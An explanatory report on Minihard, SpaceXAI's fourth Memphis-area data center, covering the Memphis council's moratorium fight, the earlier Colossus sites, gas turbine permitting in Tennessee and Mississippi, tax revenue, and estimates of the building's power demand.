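# Minihard, the Fourth SpaceXAI Data Center That Prompted Memphis's Moratorium Proposal

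## The fourth data center in brief, and the background to it

Minihard is the fourth data center in the Memphis area for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. The company is building it at 5414 Tulane Road in Memphis, Tennessee, on land it already owned. Musk named it in a post on X on July 29, 2026. On August 18, members of the Memphis City Council proposed a one-year pause on new data centers in the city, and one of them complained that the council had known nothing about the project.

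That member was JB Smiley Jr., a sponsor of the pause. Wittenberg (2026), in *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’*, reported that Smiley decided to propose it after learning from social media that the company was already building. The August 19 article places Musk's post two weeks earlier, which is slightly too late, because Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*, had reported on July 30 that Musk "appeared to acknowledge" a building called Minihard. On October 20, the long pause failed on a 6–6 tie and the council passed a 135-day halt instead, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*.

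### What an AI data center does with its power

A data center is a building full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. In an AI data center, most of the computing is done by graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. During training, they repeatedly adjust the internal numbers of an AI model until it predicts its training data well. During inference, they run the finished model to answer users. SpaceXAI has its own model, Grok, which powers the chatbot of the same name, but the company also sells computing capacity to others. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic, which develops the competing Claude models, signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of the first Memphis data center.

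The electricity demand follows from the number of chips. *Colossus 2* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers partly through satellite images, draws on SpaceX's own filing to describe the first group of machines at the company's second site. The group has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and needs about 210 megawatts (MW, or million watts), which is roughly 1.9 kilowatts for each processor and its share of the server around it. A household space heater on high draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so the building uses as much power as well over 100,000 space heaters. Because idle chips earn no money, the company has a strong incentive to run them day and night.

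The comparison with heaters is fairly literal, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and chips slow down or fail if that heat isn't removed. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool the liquid that circulates through the building and release the heat into the outside air. Epoch AI counted 121 of them at the second site in September 2025, enough by its estimate for 200 MW of computing. The company later added long arrays of fans for the same purpose. Because the heat leaving a building has to match the power entering it, Epoch AI can also estimate how much power the computers could use from the cooling equipment visible on a roof or beside a wall. This method estimates what the site can support rather than measuring what it uses, though in this case the gas turbines at the site and the company's own disclosures point to similar figures.

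Cooling needs electricity too. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, which is the facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A site with 100 MW of computers and a ratio of 1.2 would need 120 MW. In a memo he signed when SpaceX bought his AI company, Musk described today's AI as dependent on big data centers that need "immense amounts of power and cooling", Scientific American reported. He proposed putting data centers in orbit as a remedy.

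The data centers' total power demand is large enough to be a political issue in Memphis. State Representative Justin Pearson, who lives three miles from the first data center and supports the pause, wrote in an op-ed quoted by Word In Black, a news collaborative of Black publishers, that Minihard alone needs more than 300 MW and millions of gallons of drinking water for cooling. He put all four data centers at 2 gigawatts (2,000 MW), enough for a million homes. His figure for Minihard agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW for the computers there. Epoch AI put the two sites together at just under 1,300 MW of computing power in June 2026 and expects nearly 1,900 MW in early 2027, before counting the electricity for cooling. Two gigawatts is therefore a reasonable description of what the company is building toward, but probably more than it was using in August.

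### From xAI to SpaceXAI, and perhaps to SpaceXSI

Musk founded the company in 2023 as xAI. In March 2025, xAI took over X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI on February 2, 2026. The all-share deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*.

xAI's name changed more slowly than its ownership. On May 6, Musk posted that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceXAI, "the AI products from SpaceX" (China Daily, 2026). The new logo followed in July. The old company continued to exist in law. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on June 3 before selling shares to the public, still defines "xAI" as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries.

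The company may take a third name. On October 4 a user on X asked Musk about renaming it SpaceXSI, and Musk replied that "we will make that change". SI stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September should replace the term "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no date, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). Some journalists already use the new name, so stories about the same council fight call the company by three names: xAI in Wittenberg's headline in August, SpaceXAI in CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* in October, and SpaceXSI in the West Kentucky Star two days later.

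SpaceX has two classes of stock, and Musk's shares are mostly of the class that carries ten votes each. The prospectus estimated that he would hold about 82.4% of the voting power after the June offering, enough to decide any matter that goes to shareholders. The company that runs a data center doesn't always own the land and buildings, and xAI rented its first Memphis site until the spring of 2026. An affiliate of SpaceX then bought the property for $185 million from Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that renovates industrial buildings, according to public records cited in CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026).

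### Three places and a state line

Memphis lies in the southwestern corner of Tennessee, with the Mississippi River to its west and the state of Mississippi to its south. SpaceXAI's first data center, Colossus 1, occupies a former appliance factory in Southwest Memphis, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood that freed slaves founded in 1863. Whitehaven, which contains Tulane Road, is several miles to the east, on the city's southern edge. Southaven, a separate city, is south of the state line in DeSoto County, Mississippi.

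Minihard, at 5414 Tulane Road in Memphis, is much closer to the company's data center across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, than to Colossus 1, the company's original data center in Memphis. Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists the Southaven building as 0.41 miles from Minihard and 8.34 miles from Colossus 1.

Access to power helps explain why the company grouped its later buildings here. Southaven has a 780 MW gas-fired power station, which The Daily Memphian's *Colossus* places a few hundred yards from the warehouse at 5420 Tulane Road that became the second data center. In 2025 xAI also bought a former Duke Energy property in Southaven, which CoStar News describes as directly connected by transmission lines to a nearby gas plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power producer. The company put its own gas turbines on the Mississippi side as well, and Epoch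 AI suggests that it may have done so to get faster approval. This arrangement lets computers in Tennessee run on electricity from equipment that Mississippi authorities regulate. By August 2026 a power plant the company had built in Southaven supplied part of the electricity for three of its four data centers, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI could have a lot more data centers this time next year*.

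### Who decides what in Memphis

The 13-member city council passes the city's laws, called ordinances. An ordinance must win a majority at three separate votes, called readings, before it takes effect. This process is slow compared with how fast SpaceXAI builds. Word In Black reported that all 13 members voted for the pause at its first reading on August 18. At the deciding vote nine weeks later, the pause received only six votes and failed.

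The mayor runs the city's executive branch and has no vote on the council. Building permits go through a planning division that the city shares with surrounding Shelby County. The city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), supplies electricity, gas and water. A data center that wants a large supply from the local grid has to ask MLGW for it, though a company that brings its own turbines has less need to. Epoch AI's sources for the second site include an MLGW update on requests for large grid supplies.

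The council does not vote on each new building. Zoning, the rules on what an owner may do with each piece of land, settles most cases in advance. A company that wants to put a factory on a lot in a residential zone needs a change to the rules, which ordinarily goes before elected officials at a public meeting. If the lot already has industrial zoning and the rules allow the use, the company can go straight to the planning division. Staff there check the drawings against the zoning and building codes and issue the permit if they comply. The application leaves a public record, but it doesn't have to go on a council agenda.

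Colossus 1 was an earlier example of this. Its site was in an industrial zone, and Memphis had no real regulations for such facilities when it opened, according to Word In Black. Under the zoning rules, the building was an ordinary industrial use, even though it would draw as much power as a small city. The same reasoning can cover Minihard, an additional building on industrial land beside an existing data center. Because the council had no project before it to vote down, the sponsors proposed to stop approvals while officials considered new zoning requirements.

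### What "fourth" counts

Pearson's op-ed gives the simplest list: Colossus 1 and three additional data centers, whose names are a running joke at Microsoft's expense.

| Order in the Memphis area | Building | Location | Order inside Memphis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Colossus 1 | Paul R. Lowry Road, Southwest Memphis, Tennessee | First |
| Second | Macrohard | 5420 Tulane Road, Whitehaven, Memphis, Tennessee | Second |
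| Third | Macroharder | 2400 Stateline Road West, Southaven, Mississippi | Outside the city |
| Fourth | Minihard | 5414 Tulane Road, Whitehaven, Memphis, Tennessee | Third |

Minihard is the fourth data center in the metropolitan area and the third inside the city. The pause would not cover the one in Southaven, because a Memphis ordinance has no force in Mississippi. Work at that site, less than a mile from Memphis, was continuing in September, The Daily Memphian reported in *A data-center moratorium in Memphis won't stop the booming SpaceXAI business*.

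Other sources count the data centers differently because they group the buildings differently. In SpaceX's prospectus, "COLOSSUS" is the flagship on Paul R. Lowry Road, and "COLOSSUS II" covers the data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, which the company treats as parts of one training cluster. Epoch AI likewise lists several buildings under a single Colossus 2 entry. Data Center Map uses that name only for the Tulane Road warehouse and lists the Southaven building separately. A statement about "Colossus 2" may therefore refer to one building or to a campus in two states, and figures for its power or chips are hard to interpret without knowing which. "Macrohard" is also ambiguous, because the prospectus uses it as the name of a project to create a software company operated entirely by AI.

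The count also depends on the date. By September 2026 the company was planning another data center, on land it had bought from the city of Southaven. Hardiman wrote in *SpaceXAI planning data center on land bought from Southaven* that it would join three known data centers on the nearby campus. With Colossus 1 across town, the area would then have five, while the number inside Memphis would stay at three.

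## The three data centers that came before

JB Smiley complained that the council knew nothing about Minihard. Council members also had little notice of xAI's first Memphis data center, which they learned about in June 2024, on the day of its public announcement or the night before. The local chamber of commerce announced that site and the second one. News of the third building came from property records and a post by Musk.

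### Colossus 1

The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's main business association, called a press conference at short notice on June 5, 2024, and announced that xAI would build a "Gigafactory of Compute" in Memphis. Ted Townsend, the chamber's chief executive, would not give the location, citing "global security concerns". Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whose council district includes the site, learned of the project from the evening news. Mayor Paul Young, the chamber and representatives of the utilities had known beforehand, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer*, a story by NPR. Utility officials who received briefings had signed nondisclosure agreements.

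Mayor Young wrote in a City of Memphis newsletter in June 2025 that nobody had asked him to sign a nondisclosure agreement and that his decisions on the project had been transparent. If so, he was free to tell the council, which makes it harder to explain why its members didn't know.

xAI had reportedly considered eight places around the country. Musk has said that a new building could have taken up to two years, so the company looked for a vacant factory instead, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The old Electrolux plant had 785,000 square feet of floor space on 217 acres, and it came with heavy electrical feeds and a cooling tower. Musk said that the computers came online over Labor Day weekend, 122 days after the start. Counting back from that weekend puts the start in early May, about a month before most of the council had heard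 of the project. The building now holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

xAI did not need a council vote because the site was zoned for industrial use, and it did not ask for tax incentives, which would have brought the project before a public body, according to a ProPublica investigation of the chamber's role. Companies that move to Memphis typically negotiate property tax cuts of as much as 75% for a set number of years. Young has often cited xAI's willingness to pay in full as a point in its favor. It is, but forgoing the incentives also removed the most likely occasion for a public hearing.

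The chamber also did most of the work of bringing xAI to Memphis, according to ProPublica, and then assigned five people to a "round-the-clock concierge service" for the company. It ran xAI's public relations and held at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project, but no open ones. In June 2025 it mailed residents a postcard with the logos of nine agencies that it said had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the data center. Two of them, including MLGW, told reporters that they had no such authority, and Bobby White, the chamber official who wrote the text, said he had used the word regulatory "loosely". Only two of the nine, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the county health department, clearly oversee the air pollution that residents were worried about.

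### The Colossus 1 turbines

The air pollution came from gas turbines, which burn natural gas to drive electric generators. xAI wanted 150 MW for the site at full capacity. MLGW had approved 50 MW, but the other 100 MW needed the Tennessee Valley Authority's consent. Rather than wait, xAI brought in portable turbines, each about the size of a semitrailer. At least 16 were on the site by June 12, 2024, a week after the announcement, according to a July 2026 letter to Musk published by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026).

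None of these turbines had an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department told NPR that it regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and that the EPA was responsible for them until then. The EPA said it had issued no permits either and was looking into the matter. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that later represented the NAACP against xAI, argued that the Clean Air Act has no such exemption for turbines and that xAI had needed permits from the start.

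xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, for 15 permanent turbines. A few months later, the law center had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. Young's newsletter of June 13 put the number at 21 and called them legal, under federal rules that he said allowed temporary power for up to 365 days. Both counts could be right for different dates, since the law center said only that up to 35 had operated "at times". The legal defense was weaker, because by then the first turbines had been there for about a year. Four days later, the NAACP and the law center gave notice that they intended to sue, and one of the center's lawyers pointed out that the 364 days were over in any case, as Sainz (2025), in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*, reported. xAI replied that the units complied with all applicable laws.

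The health department issued the permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025, without publicly explaining its decision, and the law center appealed to the county's air pollution board. In January 2026 the EPA stated in a new rule that it had always treated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources of pollution. The rule supports the law center's reading, but it came too late to matter much at Colossus 1. According to one of the center's attorneys, the temporary turbines had left the site around the time similar ones began to appear in Mississippi.

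### Macrohard

The second data center also became public after the company had acquired the property. In March 2025, the chamber said that xAI had bought a 1-million-square-foot property at a second location in the area. This was the warehouse at 5420 Tulane Road. The Daily Memphian reported that contractors were already cutting down the pines in front of it in late February, when the public didn't know what the building was for. xAI had been focused on the warehouse for months.

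The first group of machines at Colossus 2 has roughly 110,000 GB200 processors. Scientific American estimates that the full site has at least twice as many processors as Colossus 1, which would mean over 440,000.

The chamber's announcement left open how the company would power them. Opponents said that xAI planned to install 45 to 90 turbines in Memphis. In his June newsletter, Young called this false and wrote that "the power solution for their second site hasn't been determined". Two months later, a consultant for xAI told Mississippi regulators that 13 turbines would be running in Southaven, just across the state line, by early September. Young's denial was correct about Memphis, but only because the company put the turbines in another state. By July 2026, the regulators had counted 69 in Southaven.

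### Macroharder

The technology news site The Information was the first to report, on December 30, 2025, that xAI had bought a third building, in Southaven next to Colossus 2. It cited property records and a person familiar with the matter. Musk confirmed the purchase on X the same day and said the building would bring xAI's computing capacity to almost 2 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025). Hardiman (2025) reported the news to Memphis readers that afternoon in *XAI buys building for 3rd Memphis-area data center in Southaven*.

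The building is an 810,000-square-foot warehouse, slightly larger than the Electrolux plant. Musk says it is filled with GB300s, a newer Nvidia processor than the GB200.

In Memphis in 2024, nobody had told council members anything, but at least one elected official in Southaven knew about the project there in advance. William Jerome, an alderman (a member of the city's legislature), signed his first nondisclosure agreement a few days before the project became public. It barred him from discussing the project publicly until the company had announced it, so he could not ask the people he represented what they thought. He told Scientific American that the city has nothing to hide and that xAI "has not done anything illegal". He also advised other cities to check their zoning and to put data centers far from homes.

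Southaven had strong financial reasons to accept. Its mayor estimated in January 2026 that the company's expansion could create more than 100 jobs and raise about $60 million for the city, its schools and DeSoto County, Scientific American reported. George Payne, another alderman, said that AI scared him to death but that "it's hard for any community to just say no."

### The case for the investment, and the taxes so far

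In Memphis, too, the company based its case on tax revenue. At a health department hearing in April 2025, Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, read a statement estimating that taxes from the data center would probably exceed $100 million by the next year and would help pay for schools, firefighters, police and parks. He left before the public comments began. xAI also said it was creating hundreds of jobs and spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant. The chamber expected about 500 well-paid jobs, whereas Microsoft says it employs about 50 people at each of its data centers.

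Young argues that southwest Memphis has gone without investment for decades and that this is a rare chance to pay for some. He told the council he wanted children to be able to walk to school safely and older people to stay in their homes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Memphis leaders excited about revenue from xAI but lawsuit looms*. By September 2026 he was distancing himself from Musk personally while still defending the investment, according to the headline of Black Information Network's *Memphis Mayor Says He's 'Not For' Elon Musk, Defends SpaceXAI Ties* (2026).

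Many residents think the harm outweighs the benefits. Opponents accuse city leaders of hiding their dealings with xAI and trading people's health for revenue. Marilyn Gooch, whose family has lived in Boxtown for seven generations, told ProPublica that "not all money is good money". The area was badly polluted before xAI arrived. A 2013 study by University of Memphis researchers put the cancer risk from 13 airborne carcinogens in southwest Memphis at four times the national average. The study came out 11 years before the data center opened, so it can't show any harm from it, but it helps explain why people there objected so strongly to another source of pollution.

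Tax revenue from xAI has so far been well short of the company's estimate. xAI paid Shelby County about $12.5 million in property taxes for 2025, and the county projected almost $28 million once the second data center was on its tax rolls, according to The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double* (March 2026). The city doesn't appear to have published a total, but it is meant to set aside a quarter of its receipts for nearby neighborhoods, and the amount set aside implies a total of about $13 million, slightly more than the $12 million Young had predicted. If the city's revenue grows as fast as the county's, the two together would receive less than $60 million a year, compared with Mayo's estimate of $100 million.

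The Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* (April 2025) made a related point. The expected bill was far lower than it could have been given the $12 billion that the company was said to have invested, which amounted to a tax break for a company that had not formally received one. Even so, the money matters to the city. In November 2026 Memphis was $16.6 million ahead of its budget, and SpaceX's property taxes were part of the reason, according to The Daily Memphian's *Why is Memphis $16.6 million ahead?*

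### The 25% rule

On August 19, 2025, the council voted 11–0 to direct part of this revenue to the neighborhoods around the data centers (Dries, 2025, *City Council votes on xAI tax revenue, MATA money, Oak Court OK*). Young had told residents that the measure "mandates" spending 25% of xAI's city property tax within five miles of the facility, but Memphis City Council's *Ordinance No. 5953* is weaker. Each year's allocation is subject to the council's budget, and the council may appropriate as much of the 25% as it "deems necessary and appropriate". The amount also falls by whatever other public bodies spend specifically on the same areas that year.

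The ordinance covers only land inside Memphis, so homes in Southaven don't benefit from it, even those close to Tulane Road. It applies to AI computers and equipment anywhere in the city, not just at listed addresses, so on a plain reading it will also cover the machines in Minihard.

Young and others have often mentioned $100 million in connection with the rule. The ordinance gives this as the total the city intends for the affected areas, including money from other public bodies, and requires the council to review whether to continue once spending reaches it. At the 2026 rate of $3.26 million a year, reaching $100 million would take about 30 years, so Young's hope of passing it within a decade depends on much larger tax payments from the later buildings.

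In July 2026, city officials presented a plan for the first year's money, $3,259,282. The plan covers only the area around Colossus 1, with a separate plan for Whitehaven to follow. Home repairs would get $1.4 million, through interest-free loans that the city forgives if the owner stays for five years. Another $500,000 would pay residents to clean up the neighborhood, and $400,000 would go to groups working on crime prevention and youth programs, The Tri-State Defender reported. Environmental education, environmental monitoring and the distribution of cooling devices would share $220,000, about 7% of the total.

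That last share was the main point of contention. The city could cite a survey in which residents ranked home repair first and public safety second. But some residents and advocates said the process behind the recommendations had played down their top priority, environmental health, according to MLK50, a Memphis news organization. Council member Jerri Green complained that the plan had $1.5 million for things the city was "already supposed to be doing" and nothing for the community's specific health concerns, the Memphis Flyer reported. Renee Sekander, the mayor's deputy chief of staff, answered that repairs would help people with asthma by improving the air in their homes. That argument is reasonable for indoor air but does not address turbine emissions. A September town hall ended abruptly after residents rejected the plan and demanded money for health care, according to The Daily Memphian's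 *Southwest Memphis residents balk at city officials' $3.2 million SpaceXAI tax fund*.

The repair program was open by mid-November. Its maximum loan was $25,000, down from the $30,000 proposed in July (Hackett, 2026, *City Uses Data Center Tax Revenue to Assist Memphians with Home Repair*). Its budget had apparently grown to $2 million (Haslam, 2026, *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*), enough to repair 80 homes at $25,000 each in an area with about 11,000. Hackett, a blogger who lives in Memphis, approved of the program but not of the process that led to it, recalling the early days "when residents would learn of massive new projects from Elon's tweets".

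### The recycled-water plant

The other large benefit Memphis expected was a plant to clean wastewater for industrial cooling. Memphis gets its drinking water from an aquifer, an underground layer of water-bearing sand and rock, and MLGW expected Colossus 1 to need a million gallons of water a day at full capacity. The recycling plant would also supply the Tennessee Valley Authority's gas plant and a nearby steel mill. xAI's original plan did not include the recycling plant, and Young wrote in another City of Memphis newsletter in April 2026 that it was part of the project "solely because we asked for it".

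The plant also led to one of the council's few votes on xAI. In March 2025 it voted 9 to 1, with one abstention, to sell the company 13 acres of city land for $820,000. The city had bought the whole 65-acre parcel for $200,000 several years earlier. Sarah Houston, who runs the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer, saw the plant as a possible solution. Cooper-Sutton cast the only vote against the sale, arguing that nearby residents had a right to answers "before the fact".

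Construction of the wastewater recycling plant began in October 2025, according to Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*, and stopped the following April. Hardiman (2026) noted in *City of Memphis confident that SpaceX will finish water recycling plant* that The Daily Memphian broke the news. On April 9, Musk posted that the company needed to finish Colossus 2 first and would then build the plant.

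MLGW officials had been among the few people who knew about Colossus 1 before its announcement. This time, the utility's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the council that "we learned at the same time as everyone else". He said xAI had restructured and had an entirely new engineering team. The stop surprised even the company's project manager, according to the letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The manager first said work had been going "full bore", and later that he was under a gag order.

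Young insisted that "completion is not optional", but the city had no binding agreement to enforce. When council members pressed the city attorney, Tannera George Gibson, she acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership". Lack of money doesn't explain the delay. Houston estimated that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million, less than three days of what Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX for computing capacity. Council member Jeff Warren attributed the delay to the company being in "a race against time", and Musk's post supports that explanation.

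In early June, company representatives told congressional staff that the delay would last four months, until August. Two weeks later, after meeting with SpaceXAI's president, Young announced that work would resume by the end of March 2027. Residents responded by asking for the commitment in writing (Johnson, 2026, *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility*). In September, the company sent a letter promising to resume work in January, and city officials confirmed that date on November 20 (The Daily Memphian, *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI's wastewater-treatment plant will resume*). If the company meets that date, construction of the plant will have been paused for about nine months.

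## Minihard: its owner, site, machines and power

SpaceXAI's three earlier data centers occupy a former factory and two former warehouses. Minihard is new, so the company could choose a compact shape. In March 2026, xAI applied for a permit to build a four-story building about 75 feet high, with roughly 312,000 square feet of floor space and a value of $659 million, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans $659M expansion at Memphis supercomputer site*. xAI did not say at the time what the building was for.

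### The land and its owner

The building stands on a 79-acre parcel at 5414 Tulane Road, which Data Center Map's *5414 Tulane Road* places 0.23 miles from Macrohard. If the four floors are equal in size, each covers about 78,000 square feet, so the building takes up about 2% of the land. The company needs some of the rest for outdoor equipment, and Epoch AI expects the company to add three more arrays of cooling fans.

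xAI had probably owned the land for a year before it applied. In March 2025 it bought the Macrohard warehouse together with two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers. The Minihard parcel is probably one of the two. Published accounts of the permit name xAI as the applicant but don't name the legal entity that holds the title. It may well be a subsidiary, since one called MZX Tech owns the site of the company's power plant in Southaven, Scientific American reported.

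The $659 million permit value almost certainly excludes the computers. Epoch AI estimates that the capital cost of the whole Colossus 2 campus will rise from $35.8 billion to $58 billion by the time the company finishes Minihard, which it calls Building 3. The permit value is about 3% of that increase, though it is still high for a building alone, at roughly $2,100 per square foot.

### 220,000 processors on four floors

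Musk wrote in his July 29 post that Minihard would have 220,000 GB300s, the same number as Macroharder, but "in an improved, much denser configuration", according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). He said both buildings would use "800gig NICs", network interface cards that connect each processor's server to the rest of the cluster and can carry 800 gigabits of data per second. Processors training a large model must constantly exchange results, so the speed of these links limits how many can usefully work on the same job.

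A rough comparison of floor areas shows that Minihard is denser than Macroharder. Macroharder has 810,000 square feet for 220,000 processors, or about 3.7 square feet each. Minihard fits the same number into 39% of the space, or about 1.4 square feet each. If its servers use about 400 MW, the figure in SpaceX's prospectus, Minihard would use nearly 1,300 watts for every square foot of its four floors, close to the power of a household space heater.

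This comparison probably overstates the difference in how densely the company packs its servers. Macroharder was a warehouse before xAI bought it, so it was sized for its previous user, and part of the floor may be empty or hold something other than computers. Both figures cover the whole building, including corridors, electrical rooms and offices, but not the coolers and batteries outside, which take up a lot of land and which a denser building needs just as much. Minihard's area comes from the March application, and the company could have changed the design since. The number of processors in each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, would be a better comparison, but Musk didn't give it.

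Stacking the floors shortens the cables between racks, and a purpose-built structure can have the pipes and electrical capacity that a particular generation of hardware needs. Scientific American describes data centers as "increasingly shrink-wrapped around the hardware of their moment" and notes that new construction is sometimes more efficient than a retrofit. But a building designed so closely around the GB300 may be harder to adapt to its successors.

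### How much electricity the building needs

SpaceX said in its prospectus that the next phase of expansion at Colossus 2 would add at least 220,000 GB300 processors and over 400 megawatts of "compute power". That works out to about 1.8 kilowatts per processor, which is plausible because the prospectus figures for the two earlier groups of machines at the campus work out to 1.9 and 2.0 kilowatts.

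Broadband Breakfast took the passage to refer to Minihard. Epoch AI thinks it describes Macroharder, whose machines it believes were already running by June 15, when Minihard had only half a roof. Epoch AI's reading fits the dates better. The disagreement matters little for estimating power, because Musk says the two buildings will have the same number of the same processors.

The building's full demand is higher than the 400 MW of compute power. Epoch AI interprets "compute power" as the power of the servers that hold the processors, and its estimates for all the computing equipment at the campus are consistently about 14% higher. On that basis, Minihard's computing equipment would need about 455 MW. To account for cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies by default by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and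 by 1.4 for others, which would put Minihard's peak demand at roughly 550 to 640 MW.

That range is approximate. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and says data centers typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity. SemiAnalysis's *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) gives a similar figure for Minihard, 450 to 500 MW. State Representative Justin Pearson's "more than 300 MW" was, if anything, an understatement.

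### The grid

Tulane Road looks well placed for grid power because a large substation belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the city utility, MLGW, stands just west of the Macrohard warehouse, according to a May update (MLGW, 2025). That spring xAI discussed using up to 1.1 GW at the site. Hardiman (2025) reported in *XAI’s second data center could use enough electricity to power 40%* that MLGW did not expect to deliver that much soon and was not formally studying it.

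xAI went ahead without it. On July 22, 2025, MLGW said that it was supplying about half a megawatt at 5420 Tulane Road, through an ordinary service agreement, and was "not supplying power to their supercomputer". That is enough for lighting and offices. The utility's chief executive, Doug McGowen, expected its contribution to stay small and thought that TVA might not provide much either, according to Hardiman (2025), in *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*.

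Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power* in August 2026 that SpaceXAI had asked TVA to supply more electricity directly to the Colossus 2 campus. A direct supply would make the company less dependent on MLGW, the part of the electricity system that Memphis owns.

### The gas plant in Southaven

Most of the campus's power has come from gas turbines at the former Duke Energy site, about a mile south of Macrohard, that xAI bought in 2025. In August 2025, Southaven Mayor Darren Musselwhite wrote that the site would probably power the Tulane Road data center, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025).

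The number of temporary turbines rose much faster than xAI had publicly indicated. In January 2026 the company said it was running 27. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality counted 46 at the site in May, 60 in June and 69 in July. By then the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW, which Scientific American compared to that of the largest power plants in the state.

Mississippi had decided that portable turbines could run without air permits for up to 12 months. On July 30, when the first ones were about to reach that limit, a state commission signed an agreement with MZX Tech. It let 13 turbines run until the end of 2026 because construction of their permanent replacement was behind schedule. It set staggered deadlines for the others, and the 42 that had arrived during 2026 could stay into 2027. In a statement that now appears under the name SpaceXSI, the company said it would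 start removing turbines as early as August and remove all 69 by July 2027. It also promised to invest in equipment to clean its mobile turbines' exhaust.

The replacement is also a gas plant, with a permit for 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1,200 MW. At least 27 of them were under construction in July. More than 300 people came to the state's hearing on the permit, and everyone who spoke opposed it. According to local news reports, nobody from the permit board attended and nobody from xAI spoke.

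The permanent plant will be too small for the campus once Minihard is running at full capacity. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 1,531 MW of computing power in early 2027. Adding even the lower allowance of 20% for overheads brings peak demand to more than 1,800 MW, about 600 MW more than the permitted turbines can produce. The temporary turbines could cover the difference for a while, but the agreement requires them all to be removed by July 2027. This may be why the company went to TVA.

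### Batteries

The campus also has batteries. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, reported in November that the company was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage at Colossus 2 and that the site could soon have the largest battery installation in the world. Fully charged, that much storage could run Minihard's servers for almost 15 hours.

The batteries don't generate power, so they can't close a lasting gap between supply and demand, but they help with shorter problems. During training, a cluster's power use can jump or drop within seconds as thousands of processors start and finish the same step together. Gas turbines respond slowly to these swings, so the batteries absorb them. The batteries can also keep the computers running if a turbine fails, or store spare power when demand is low for use when it peaks.

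### Which supply is for Minihard?

No source establishes exactly where Minihard's electricity will come from. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), a Russian trade-press article that draws on Data Center Dynamics, reported in early August that it wasn't known whether the company had enough power for another 220,000 processors. Later that month, Hardiman reported that the Southaven plant partly supplied three of the four data centers. These three are presumably the ones on the Colossus 2 campus, including Minihard, since Colossus 1 has its own turbines.

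The company has made only a general promise about power. In March 2026, the month of the permit application, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said at a White House event that xAI would develop 1.2 GW as the primary power source for its supercomputer. Teslarati quoted her as adding, "That will be for every additional data center as well." Taken literally, this means Minihard would have a dedicated supply, but she may have meant only that the company would keep building its own power plants. She was speaking in support of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which the administration asks AI companies to provide or pay for the power they need. The pledge has no means of enforcement.

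Minihard will most likely share the campus's power sources, which are gas power from Southaven, batteries to smooth it, and as much grid power as TVA agrees to deliver. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX now builds sites so quickly that "the power supply is often identified mid-flight".

### The lawsuit over the turbines

The NAACP's lawsuit could therefore affect Minihard, even though the turbines are in another state. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, published the notice of intent to sue in February 2026, and the suit followed in April. It targeted xAI and MZX Tech over 27 turbines, according to Cleanroom Technology's *Musk confirms fourth SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis*. Broadband Breakfast dates the suit to February, probably because of the notice.

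The main legal question is whether dozens of portable machines running together on one site count as a single stationary source of pollution. If they do, the NAACP argues, the Clean Air Act required a permit. The company relied on Mississippi's 12-month exemption. The EPA's January 2026 rule on portable turbines made that position harder to defend, and the July agreement does little to support it, since 13 of the supposedly temporary machines may now stay longer than the exemption's limit.

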